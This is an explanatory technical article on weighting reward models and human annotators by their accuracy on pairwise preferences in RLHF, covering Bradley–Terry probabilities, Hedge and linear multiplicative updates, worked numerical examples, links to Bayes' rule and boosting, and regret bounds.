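# Weighting Reward Models and Annotators by Their Accuracy on Pairwise Preferences

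## What is being weighted, and why not count every source equally?

Accuracy weighting combines several judgements about which of two responses is better. The judges can be people or neural networks that imitate people's choices, and the method treats both the same way. Every judge starts with equal weight. As real preferences come in, the system compares them with each judge's predictions and shifts weight towards the judges whose predictions were closest.

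A language model that has only learned to predict text and copy good examples can still give unhelpful or unsafe answers, and good examples are expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Training on such comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparisons usually come from many people, who often disagree.

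### From comparisons to probabilities

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response was preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes early experiments in which the responses were one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could pick a clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average.

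Interfaces for text vary more. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces a choice. Labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Labelers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine.

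Most of this detail disappears before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the pair to "chosen" and "rejected". The observed preference is then 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. Some pairs can be labeled without a human. For example, if the prompt demands an answer in lowercase, a few lines of code can find the winner.

A reward model turns these pairs into scores. Developers often build one by taking a language model, removing its final layer and attaching a new one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. To get from numbers to choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability that someone prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

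$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and the result is the preference probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because only the difference between scores matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess.

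Training adjusts the scores so that recorded winners get higher probabilities. The penalty on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded winner. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if A won and 1.31 if B won.

People don't follow the formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is obviously better. That assumption caps the preference probability at 0.95, however wide the gap in scores.

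Developers use the reward model to train the policy (the language model) to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. In DPO, a response's score is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference copy.

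### People and models as sources

A reward model gives a probability for any pair of responses through the Bradley–Terry formula, and a system can also ask a person for one. In Hao and Duan's (2024) *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each labeler reads two responses and reports a probability that the first will win. An annotator who only picks the winner is in effect reporting 0 or 1. A reward model, one output head of a shared network and a human annotator can therefore all count as a *source*, meaning anything whose preference judgements the system weights.

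A reward model's probabilities may need calibrating first, because such models can be overconfident. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) ran open reward models over whole datasets, one of 83,000 preference entries and another of 77,000, to get a preference probability for each pair. It then used half of each dataset to calibrate those probabilities, so that responses given a 0.9 chance of being preferred are preferred closer to nine times in ten.

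The main practical difference between reward models and human annotators is how many pairs they can label. Anyone can query a model on any pair at any time, but no human annotator could work through 83,000 pairs. The dataset in *HelpSteer2* (2024) had about 1,000 annotators for 10,681 prompts, and any two annotators rarely saw the same samples. With three to five annotators per pair, that works out to roughly 30 to 50 pairs per person.

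An annotator's accuracy is hard to estimate from a few dozen pairs. If an annotator is right 73% of the time, an estimate from 40 pairs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two annotators could easily be luck. Comparing annotators is even harder in datasets such as PRISM, a collection of conversations with many language models, because each conversation has only one participant and no two people judge the same item.

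People are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases, including 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. The sample is tiny, but it suggests a limit on how well any source could predict a single choice. A reward model that scores each response separately gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated. Language models prompted to act as judges are less consistent. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested three and found that swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of items.

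### Why equal weights are the default

An ensemble combines the outputs of several reward models, or several heads of one network, into one judgement. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained each member of an ensemble on a different random resample of the comparisons, put the outputs on a common scale and took the plain average. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) lists the mean as the simplest way to combine members, alongside more cautious rules such as taking the lowest score. For human labels, the equivalent is a majority vote or a simple average, which Hao and Duan (2024) describe as current practice.

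There are good reasons to average the sources equally. If they make independent errors of similar size, the errors partly cancel. The variance of the average is then inversely proportional to the number of sources, so averaging four sources halves the typical error. Equal weighting also doesn't require knowing which source is best, so there is no risk of estimating the weights badly.

Combining human labels improves accuracy, but by less than the theory predicts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If three labelers were each right 72% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 81% of the time. The gap could exist because labelers make mistakes on the same hard pairs, and the researchers' own inconsistency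 could also contribute.

In the same project, leaving out workers with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model, and including labels that workers had given with low confidence was better than dropping them. These results cast some doubt on weighting, because they suggest that even weak sources provide useful information. But dropping a worker is a crude kind of weighting, and a gentler one might do better.

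### When equal weights lose information

Feedback is heterogeneous when the people giving preferences differ in skill, values or both. Liu and colleagues note that the standard reward model treats every label as if it came from the same person. It is hard to judge how much annotators differ by looking at how often they agree.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. But these rates don't measure accuracy. If each pair has a right answer and two equally accurate people err independently, 73% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time. If there is no right answer, the same figure could come from two people who make no mistakes but have different preferences.

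When sources differ in skill, counting them equally can be less accurate than using the best one alone. If one source is right 85% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among the three is right 81% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives the 65% and 85% figures as the ends of its range for agreement between labelers and researchers. The real gap in skill is probably smaller, since the 65% is for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons and the 85% is for the best labelers on the easiest.

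Sources can also be good at different things. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a test in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one good response out of four. Two of its entries show the pattern well:

| Source | Math | Focus (spotting on-topic answers) | Average over six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), a small dedicated reward model | 77.6 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge | 89.8 | 80.5 | 79.5 |

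Equal weights give the source that is worse at math half the influence on math prompts. A single learned weight per source would not fix this and could make it worse, because the source that is better on average is the one that is worse at math. The weights would have to depend on the kind of prompt. Some of these differences come from training data. In the benchmark paper's own training experiments, one dataset helped reward models most with focus and safety, another helped most with factuality, and a mixture of the two did better on average than either alone. Human annotators' expertise also varies by subject, which is presumably why *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used specialists for code, science and languages other than English. Those three areas make up over half of its 40,476 samples.

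"Accuracy" starts to be the wrong word when annotators differ in values or tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets. Setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better response on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When the researchers read samples of these pairs, they found that response length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while outright errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. An annotator who prefers short answers hasn't made a mistake, so giving that person a lower weight is a decision about whose taste counts.

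Averaging works badly when reward models have learned conflicting preferences. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one reward model on data about helpfulness and another on data about harmlessness. The helpfulness model correctly predicted 73.0% of the helpfulness preferences and 32.6% of the harmlessness ones, while the harmlessness model predicted 32.1% and 73.3%. Random guessing would get 50%, so each model was worse than chance on the other's data, and an equal mixture would cancel much of what both had learned. Accuracy alone can't settle what a system should do when people want different things.

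A project that sets no explicit weights still gives zero weight to anyone it didn't hire. Jha examined MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as an answer. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Either group's labels produced the same ranking of six language models, so the differences averaged out, at least for a list that short. Jha conjectures, but has not tested, that they would not average out for a reward model, because it learns from individual labels.

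Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often make up an answer on the spot because the task demands one. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators can greatly affect the results, though it doesn't prove the new verdicts right.

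### Where a weight can act

The word "weight" covers several operations in this literature, and they don't give the same results.

A weight can act on a source's vote. Each source $i$ gives its preference probability $P_i$ for the pair, and the system takes the weighted average:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i w_i P_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Hao and Duan weight the sources' preference probabilities, then train the policy with DPO on the result. Accuracy weighting fits naturally here because a preference probability and an observed preference both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them measures the error directly. Their update multiplies each source's weight by a factor that shrinks as this error grows.

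A weight can instead apply to a reward model's score, before it is converted to a probability. Lee and colleagues do this with the heads of a shared network. Averaging scores can give a different result from averaging probabilities. Suppose one reward model scores A above B by 3 points and another scores B above A by 1. Averaging the scores leaves A ahead by 1, which converts to a preference probability of 0.73. Converting each score difference first gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, which average to 0.61. A model with large score differences can therefore dominate a score average without being more accurate, so the scale of each model's scores is a problem for any rule that combines them.

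The last possibility is to weight the loss of each training example. There is only one reward model or policy, and the weight sets how strongly each preference pair affects it. Removing a worker's labels sets their weights to zero. Down-weighting contested pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as common practice, reduces a question's influence without changing how annotators are weighted relative to one another. InstructGPT's reward model was trained with such weights for a reason unrelated to annotators' skill. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 closely related pairs, so the researchers divided the loss by the number of pairs. A prompt with 36 pairs therefore counted no more than a prompt with six.

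## How does the update change the weights?

The update works in rounds, one for each preference pair or batch of pairs. It changes only how much each reward model's or annotator's next judgements will count, without retraining the model or correcting the annotator.

### One round, step by step

1. The system gives each of the $N$ sources the same weight, $1/N$.
2. Each source $i$ gives its preference probability $P_i$ for a pair.
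3. The system takes the weighted average, $P = \sum_i w_i P_i$, and uses it, for example to train a policy.
4. The observed preference $y$ (1 or 0) arrives.
5. The system computes each source's loss $\ell_i$ from $P_i$ and $y$.
6. It multiplies each weight by a factor that falls as the loss rises.
7. It divides every weight by the total, so that the weights sum to 1 again, and returns to step 2 with the next pair.

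The weights in step 3 come entirely from earlier pairs, so a source gains nothing from a pair until its outcome is known.

Equal starting weights are a default, not a requirement. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) allows any starting weights that sum to 1 and describes them as a prior. A developer who already trusts one reward model more than the others can give it a larger starting weight.

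Step 4 is the hardest because the observed preference must come from outside the sources. Hao and Duan (2024) take it from customers who use the newly trained policy. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), workers judge claims, such as those about traffic, that the platform can later check against detectors in the road.

Step 7 doesn't affect the weighted average, which divides by the total weight anyway. Hao and Duan leave it out, so their weights start at 1 and only shrink.

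### Three ways to measure the error

Let $q$ be the probability that a source gave to the response that won. If the first response won, $q$ is $P_i$, and if the second won, it is $1 - P_i$. The three usual losses are:

- **Squared loss:** $(1-q)^2$, which is the same as $(P_i - y)^2$.
- **Log loss:** $-\ln q$, the penalty that developers also use to train reward models.
- **0–1 error:** 1 if $q$ is below 0.5 and 0 if it is above. An even split can count as half an error.

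| Probability given to the winner | Squared loss | Log loss | 0–1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 1 |

Squared loss and 0–1 error never exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit. If an annotator reports only 0 or 1, squared loss and 0–1 error are identical, but a single mistake gives an infinite log loss. The annotator's weight then drops to zero and stays there, because the update only multiplies the weight. A system that uses log loss therefore has to soften such votes first, for instance by treating 0 as 0.1 and 1 as 0.9.

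### Exponential and linear factors

The exponential form, which Freund and Schapire named Hedge, is

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{-\eta \ell_k}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so after many rounds a source's weight depends only on its starting weight and its total loss. If two sources started equal, the ratio of their weights is $e^{\eta D}$, where $D$ is the gap between their total losses. With $\eta = 1$, a lead of 0.69 doubles a source's relative weight. The order of the pairs makes no difference to the final weights, and a pair on which every source has the same loss changes nothing, however badly they all did.

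The linear form replaces the exponential with a straight line. Hao and Duan use it in both papers, with squared loss averaged over the $m$ pairs in a batch:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i \left(1 - \alpha\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (P_{ij} - y_j)^2\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which they call the step size. It has to stay below 1, or a large enough loss could make a weight zero or negative. Their 2026 paper treats the exponential form with the same squared loss as a competing method, for reasons related to annotators who misreport.

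For small steps the two forms are almost the same, because

$$e^{-x} = 1 - x + \frac{x^2}{2} - \dots$$

and the linear factor keeps the first two terms. If the learning rate times the loss is 0.03, the exponential factor is 0.9704 and the linear factor is 0.97. At 0.5 they are 0.61 and 0.50. At 1 the exponential form leaves 37% of the weight and the linear form leaves nothing.

In practice the steps are likely to be small. Hao and Duan set $\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{2 \ln N / T}$ for $N$ sources and $T$ batches, which is 0.12 for five sources and 100 batches. Suppose one source has an average squared loss of 0.15 in every batch and another has 0.25, the loss from always answering 0.5. After 100 batches, the better source has 3.4 times the weight of the other under the linear form and 3.3 times under the exponential form.

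Averaging the losses over the batch has a larger effect than the choice between the two forms. A batch of 50 pairs cannot move the weights further than a single pair could, because the average loss is still at most 1. If the system summed the losses, 50 pairs could move the weights up to 50 times as far on a logarithmic scale. A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the system sums or averages the losses.

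Small steps on averaged losses also make the weights slow to change. Hao and Duan work out how long a more accurate new source needs to overtake an established one that starts with more weight. The limit is the logarithm of the ratio between their initial weights, divided by $\alpha$ times the gap in their average losses. With a weight ratio of ten to one, a loss gap of 0.1 and a step size of 0.12, the limit is 193 batches. That is almost four years at one batch a week, the update cycle they give as an example. They nevertheless present the limit as a sign that the method adapts quickly, because it grows only with the logarithm of the weight ratio.

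### Three sources and three pairs

Suppose sources A, B and C judge three preference pairs and give these probabilities to the response that won:

| Source | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.01 |

A and B are right each time, but A is fairly confident and B is barely confident. C is wrong twice, and very confident on the one pair it gets right.

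With squared loss, the exponential form and $\eta = 1$, the first pair gives factors of 0.990 for A, 0.852 for B and 0.527 for C. After normalising, the weights go from a third each to 0.418, 0.360 and 0.223. On the second pair C has the smallest loss, and its weight rises to 0.237. C's factor is still below 1, but the other factors are lower on average, and only the relative sizes of the factors matter after normalising. The third pair changes the weights to 0.469, 0.334 and 0.197.

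The weighted average gave the winners 0.57, 0.75 and 0.60 on the three pairs. Equal weights would have given them 0.57, 0.77 and 0.57. Weighting did slightly worse on the second pair because the update after the first pair had reduced the weight of the source that turned out to be best on the second.

To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose a fourth pair now arrives, and A, B and C give its first response 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Equal weights favour that response at 0.60. The last column shows the combined preference probability under each rule:

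| Rule | A | B | C | Fourth pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, squared loss, $\eta = 1$ | 0.469 | 0.334 | 0.197 | 0.52 |
| Exponential, squared loss, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.401 | 0.339 | 0.260 | 0.56 |
| Linear, squared loss, $\alpha = 0.5$, pair by pair | 0.411 | 0.344 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Linear, squared loss, $\alpha = 0.5$, one batch of three | 0.358 | 0.337 | 0.305 | 0.58 |
| Exponential, log loss, $\eta = 1$ | 0.636 | 0.273 | 0.091 | 0.44 |
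| Exponential, 0–1 error, $\eta = 1$ | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.48 |

The linear rule with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes the weights noticeably less than the exponential rule with $\eta = 1$, mostly because its learning rate is lower. When both use 0.5, their weights differ by at most 0.015, and the linear rule penalizes C more. Treating the three pairs as one batch leaves the weights close to equal.

Log loss separates the sources much more, but again mostly because its values are larger. Squared loss with $\eta = 2.24$ would give weights of 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09, nearly the same as log loss with $\eta = 1$. The two losses differ much more when a source is confident and wrong. With $\eta = 1$, if C had given the first winner a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, its final weight would fall from 0.20 to 0.15 under squared loss and from 0.09 to 0.005 under log loss.

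With 0–1 error, A and B end up tied because 0.9 and 0.6 both count as correct. C's 0.4 and 0.2 both count as full errors. This loss ignores each source's reported confidence, which discards useful information when reward models are well calibrated but may be reasonable when the probabilities mean little.

On the fourth pair, updating the weights with either log loss or 0–1 error reverses the verdict that equal weights would give. Three observed preferences are far too few to justify that much trust in A, which is a reason to start with a low learning rate.

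### Bayes' rule as a special case

With log loss and $\eta = 1$, the exponential factor is $e^{\ln q} = q$, the probability that the source gave to the observed preference. The update multiplies each weight by this probability and then normalises, which is Bayes' rule. The hypothesis behind source $i$ is that its preference probabilities are the true ones, so that when it gives 0.7, the first response has a 70% chance of being preferred. The old weight is the prior probability of that hypothesis, and the new weight is the posterior.

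In the example, A gave the three winners a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, while B gave them 0.216 and C gave them 0.072. These probabilities are in the ratio 7 to 3 to 1, so the weights are 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11. The weighted average in step 3 is also the probability a Bayesian should give to the next outcome while still unsure which source is right.

The weakness of this reading is that each hypothesis assumes exactly one source is right about every pair. None allows for one source being good at math and another at staying on topic. As data accumulate, Bayes' rule moves nearly all the weight to the source with the lowest average log loss, even when a lasting mixture would predict better. It also treats the pairs as independent evidence. If 36 pairs come from one ranking of nine responses, as they can in InstructGPT's data, the weights will move as though there were far more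 evidence than there is.

A learning rate $\eta$ below 1 softens the update by replacing each $q$ with $q^\eta$. At $\eta = 0.5$, the ratio of 7 to 3 to 1 becomes $\sqrt{7}$ to $\sqrt{3}$ to 1, which gives weights of 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19.

### Low loss against small change

There is another way to arrive at the exponential form, and it works for any loss. Suppose the system looks for new weights that would have done well on the latest pair without moving far from the old ones. The usual measure of how far one set of weights is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. The system then picks the weights $w'$ that sum to 1 and make this quantity as small as possible:

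$$\sum_i w'_i \ell_i + \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_i w'_i \ln \frac{w'_i}{w_i}$$

The first sum is the weighted loss. The second is the KL divergence, multiplied by the temperature $1/\eta$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the weights sum to 1, gives

$$\ln w'_i = \ln w_i - \eta \ell_i + \text{constant}$$

which is the Hedge update.

The first pair of the example shows the trade-off, using squared loss and $\eta = 1$. Keeping equal weights gives a total of 0.270, all of it weighted loss. Moving all the weight to A cuts the loss to 0.010 but adds a divergence of $\ln 3$, for a total of 1.109. The Hedge weights have a loss of 0.204 and a divergence of 0.032, and their total of 0.236 is the lowest possible.

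A high temperature, which corresponds to a low learning rate, penalises change heavily, so the weights stay close to where they were. At a temperature near zero, all the weight moves to whichever source did best on the latest pair. RLHF makes the same kind of trade-off when it penalises the policy for drifting from its reference copy. The linear form does not minimise this quantity exactly, but it comes very close for small steps.

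### Where the method comes from

The update is much older than RLHF. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) wanted to combine a pool of prediction algorithms without knowing in advance which would do well. An existing method, the Halving Algorithm, took a majority vote and removed every algorithm that had ever been wrong, which worked if some algorithm was perfect but otherwise emptied the pool.

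Their alternative was to reduce the weights of members that made mistakes. In the basic version, each member predicts 0 or 1, and the algorithm predicts the value with the larger total weight. Whenever the combined prediction is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each member that was wrong by a constant $\beta$ below 1. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the Halving Algorithm. The weight update is the exponential update with 0–1 error and $\beta = e^{-\eta}$, except that it skips rounds where the combined prediction is right.

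Littlestone and Warmuth also covered predictions between 0 and 1, scored by absolute loss, $|P_i - y|$. They allowed any factor between $\beta^{\ell}$ and $1 - (1-\beta)\ell$ for these predictions. The lower limit is the exponential form, and the upper limit is a straight line that meets it at losses of 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1 - \alpha$, that line is the factor Hao and Duan use. The linear form was therefore available by 1992, though with a different loss.

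They also noticed the link to Bayes' rule, and pointed to earlier work by DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman that combined probability distributions in a similar way. One of their variants keeps every weight above a minimum, so a source that did badly for a long time can recover faster than under the basic update if it becomes the best one.

Freund and Schapire removed the requirement that the sources make predictions. In their opening example, a gambler splits a fixed sum among his friends before each horse race, according to how well each has been doing. The algorithm needs only a loss between 0 and 1 for each option after every round. They proved that its total loss stays close to that of the best single option, and that the range of factors from the earlier paper still works. Squared loss and 0–1 error on preference pairs fit this setting directly, but log loss doesn't because it has no upper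 limit.

### Hedge applied to preferences

*Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 2011), which first appeared in shorter form in 1998, is an early application of Hedge to preferences. It combines several rankings of the same items, each from a source the paper calls a ranking expert. For any two items $u$ and $v$, a source's preference value is 1 if it ranks $u$ higher, 0 if it ranks $v$ higher, and 1/2 if it ranks neither higher. The combined preference is the weighted average of these values.

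Feedback is a set of pairs in which a person preferred one item to the other. It may be incomplete or contradictory. A source's loss is the average, over these pairs, of 1 minus the value it gave to the preferred item. For a source that ranks the items in every pair, this is the share of pairs it got wrong. If a source gets three pairs right and does not rank the items in a fourth, its loss is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125.

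The update multiplies each weight $w_i$ by $\beta^{\ell_i}$ and then normalises the weights. With $\beta = 0.5$, that source keeps 92% of its weight before normalising. This procedure is the same as the one for reward models and annotators, except that it uses web pages and search queries instead of responses and prompts, and has an extra step that turns the combined preferences into a single ordered list.

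Cohen and colleagues tested the update on two web-search tasks, finding the home pages of machine learning researchers and those of universities. Each source was a way of rewriting the query before sending it to the search engine AltaVista, with 16 sources for researchers and 22 for universities. One source, for instance, searched for the university's name together with "home page" in the title. Each source returned its top 30 pages, and each query had exactly one correct page. In each test, the system learned its weights from all the queries except one, then ranked the pages for that query.

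The researchers simulated two kinds of feedback. Full feedback said that the correct page was better than every other page. Click feedback said only that it was better than the pages listed above it, as if a user had scrolled past those and clicked on the right one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the number of queries for which the correct page came first, or in the top 10 or 30, was:

| System | Researchers (210): first | Top 10 | Top 30 | Universities (290): first | Top 10 | Top 30 |
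|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, full feedback | 114 | 185 | 198 | 111 | 225 | 253 |
| Learned weights, click feedback | 93 | 185 | 198 | 87 | 229 | 259 |
| Best single source for each column | 119 | 182 | 194 | 112 | 223 | 249 |
| Plain search for the name | 89 | 165 | 176 | 79 | 157 | 191 |

The learned combination did about as well as the best single source, and slightly better in the top 10 and top 30. This is a good result because the best source was picked with hindsight, separately for each column. With full feedback and moderate values of $\beta$, the combination was significantly better than 14 of the 16 sources on researchers and 21 of the 22 on universities, and not significantly worse than any of them. Performance changed little over a wide range of $\beta$.

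Click feedback did clearly worse at putting the correct page first, probably because it contains only pairs the current ranking got wrong. When the correct page is already at the top, there are no pages above it, so the system learns nothing about which sources put it there. The same thing could happen to a language model whose users give feedback only when they dislike an answer.

In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues compared the learned weights with single sources but not with an equal-weight combination of the same sources, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from the weighting and how much from pooling. They acknowledge that the feedback was cleaner than real users would provide.

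With over 200 training queries and $\beta = 0.5$, the final weights must also have been very uneven. A source whose average loss was 0.05 above the best would have ended with about 1/1,400 of the best source's weight. The system probably relied on a few nearly equal top sources, and the others mainly affected the order of pages that those top sources did not return.

### How boosting differs

Boosting also combines rankers according to their accuracy, and Freund and Schapire introduced their best-known version of it in the same paper as Hedge. But boosting weights the training examples as well. It has all the examples from the start and makes repeated passes over them. Each pass finds a simple rule that does well on the examples as currently weighted, adds it to the combination, and then shifts weight towards the examples the rule got wrong.

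RankBoost, which Freund, Iyer, Schapire and Singer developed in 1998, reweights preference pairs. Suppose a ranker orders 75% of the pairs correctly, measured by weight. Freund and Schapire's scheme divides the weight of those pairs by three and then normalises all the weights. The pairs that the ranker got wrong now carry half of the total weight instead of a quarter, so the next ranker has to do well on them.

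Hedge scores each source alone, so it has nothing that plays this role. If someone added an exact copy of A to the three-source example, the log-loss ratio would be 7 to 7 to 3 to 1, and the two copies together would hold 78% of the weight instead of 64%. A's judgments would count for more even though the copy adds no new information. Boosting would gain little from the copy, because it gets wrong exactly the pairs that the original got wrong.

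Boosting puts more and more weight on pairs that no ranker can get right. This is useful when those pairs are difficult but have a correct label. But in preference data, many of them will be labeling mistakes or matters of taste, and a combination that concentrates on them can fit noise. Hedge gives each pair the same influence however many sources get it wrong. It can also process each pair once, as it arrives, which suits a system that keeps collecting preferences while the policy trains.

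## What does the update guarantee, and how does the choice of loss matter?

The update guarantees that, over a long run, the weighted combination does almost as well as the best single source, even though nobody knows at the start which source that will be. The guarantee is only relative to the best source, because all the sources might be bad, and then no weighting rule can guarantee accurate predictions.

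*Regret* is the combination's total loss minus the total loss of the best single source in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(P_t, y_t) \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(P_{i,t}, y_t)$$

In the example with sources A, B and C, using squared loss and $\eta = 1$, the combination's total loss over the three pairs was 0.41 and A's was 0.14, so the regret was 0.27. Regret can be negative, since an average can have a lower total loss than every source in it.

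If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The bounds below hold for any sequence of pairs. They don't require the outcomes to be random or the sources to make independent errors.

The guarantees depend on the combination being a probability. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, shows that a rule that can only name a winner cannot guarantee fewer than twice the mistakes of the best source. Suppose one source always picks the first response, another always picks the second, and the outcome always goes against the combined verdict. The combination is then wrong every time, while one of the two sources is wrong at most half the time. A combination that can output 0.5 can avoid this limit.

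### A proof for the linear form

The proof tracks the sum of the weights. That sum can't fall below the weight of the best source, and it shrinks whenever the sources with most of the weight do badly, so the combination can't do much worse than the best source.

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be source $i$'s average squared loss in batch $t$, and let $L_b$ be the total loss of the best source, $b$. All the weights start at 1, so their sum before the first batch is $W_1 = N$.

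**The sum cannot fall too far.** All the weights stay positive, so the final sum is at least the final weight of the best source:

$$W_{T+1} \;\ge\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \alpha\, \ell_{b,t})$$

For $x$ between 0 and ½, $\ln(1-x) \ge -x - x^2$. If $\alpha$ is at most ½, taking logarithms gives

$$\ln W_{T+1} \;\ge\; -\alpha L_b - \alpha^2 \sum_t \ell_{b,t}^2 \;\ge\; -\alpha L_b - \alpha^2 T$$

**The sum falls when the sources err.** Let $\bar\ell_t$ be the average of the sources' losses in batch $t$, weighted by their current weights. The update shrinks the sum by exactly this average times $\alpha$:

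$$W_{t+1} = W_t\,(1 - \alpha \bar\ell_t) \;\le\; W_t\, e^{-\alpha \bar\ell_t}$$

After $T$ batches, $\ln W_{T+1} \le \ln N - \alpha \sum_t \bar\ell_t$.

**Putting the two together.** The lower limit on $\ln W_{T+1}$ cannot exceed the upper one, so

$$\sum_t \bar\ell_t \;\le\; L_b + \frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + \alpha T$$

Squared loss is convex, so the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. If two equally weighted sources give the winner probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses average 0.25, but the loss of their average prediction, 0.6, is only 0.16. The combination's total loss is therefore at most the sum of the sources' average losses, $\sum_t \bar\ell_t$, and its regret is at most $\ln N/\alpha + \alpha T$.

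The first term is the cost of not knowing which source is best, and it is large when the weights move slowly. The second is the cost of overreacting to individual batches. Hao and Duan take a slightly longer route through the exponential form, which makes the second term $9\alpha T/8$. Their step size, $\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{2 \ln N/T}$, makes the two terms equal and gives

$$R_T \le 3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

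The shorter proof with $\alpha = \sqrt{\ln N/T}$ gives $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$, which is about 6% lower.

### Why some losses have smaller bounds

For log loss and squared loss, the exponential form has a bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, because both losses are exp-concave. A loss is exp-concave at learning rate $\eta$ if $e^{-\eta \ell}$, as a function of the prediction, never curves upwards. Mourtada and Maillard (2017) use this property throughout their analysis in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*.

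With the exponential form, each round multiplies the sum of the weights by the weighted average of $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$. If the loss is exp-concave, that average is at most $e^{-\eta \ell}$ for the combined prediction. The sum therefore shrinks at least as fast as the combination's own loss requires, and it still can't fall below the best source's weight, $e^{-\eta L_b}$. Comparing the two gives

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta}$$

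The proof for the linear form approximates a logarithm in each round, which loosens the bound. The proof here needs no such approximation, so its bound has no term containing $T$.

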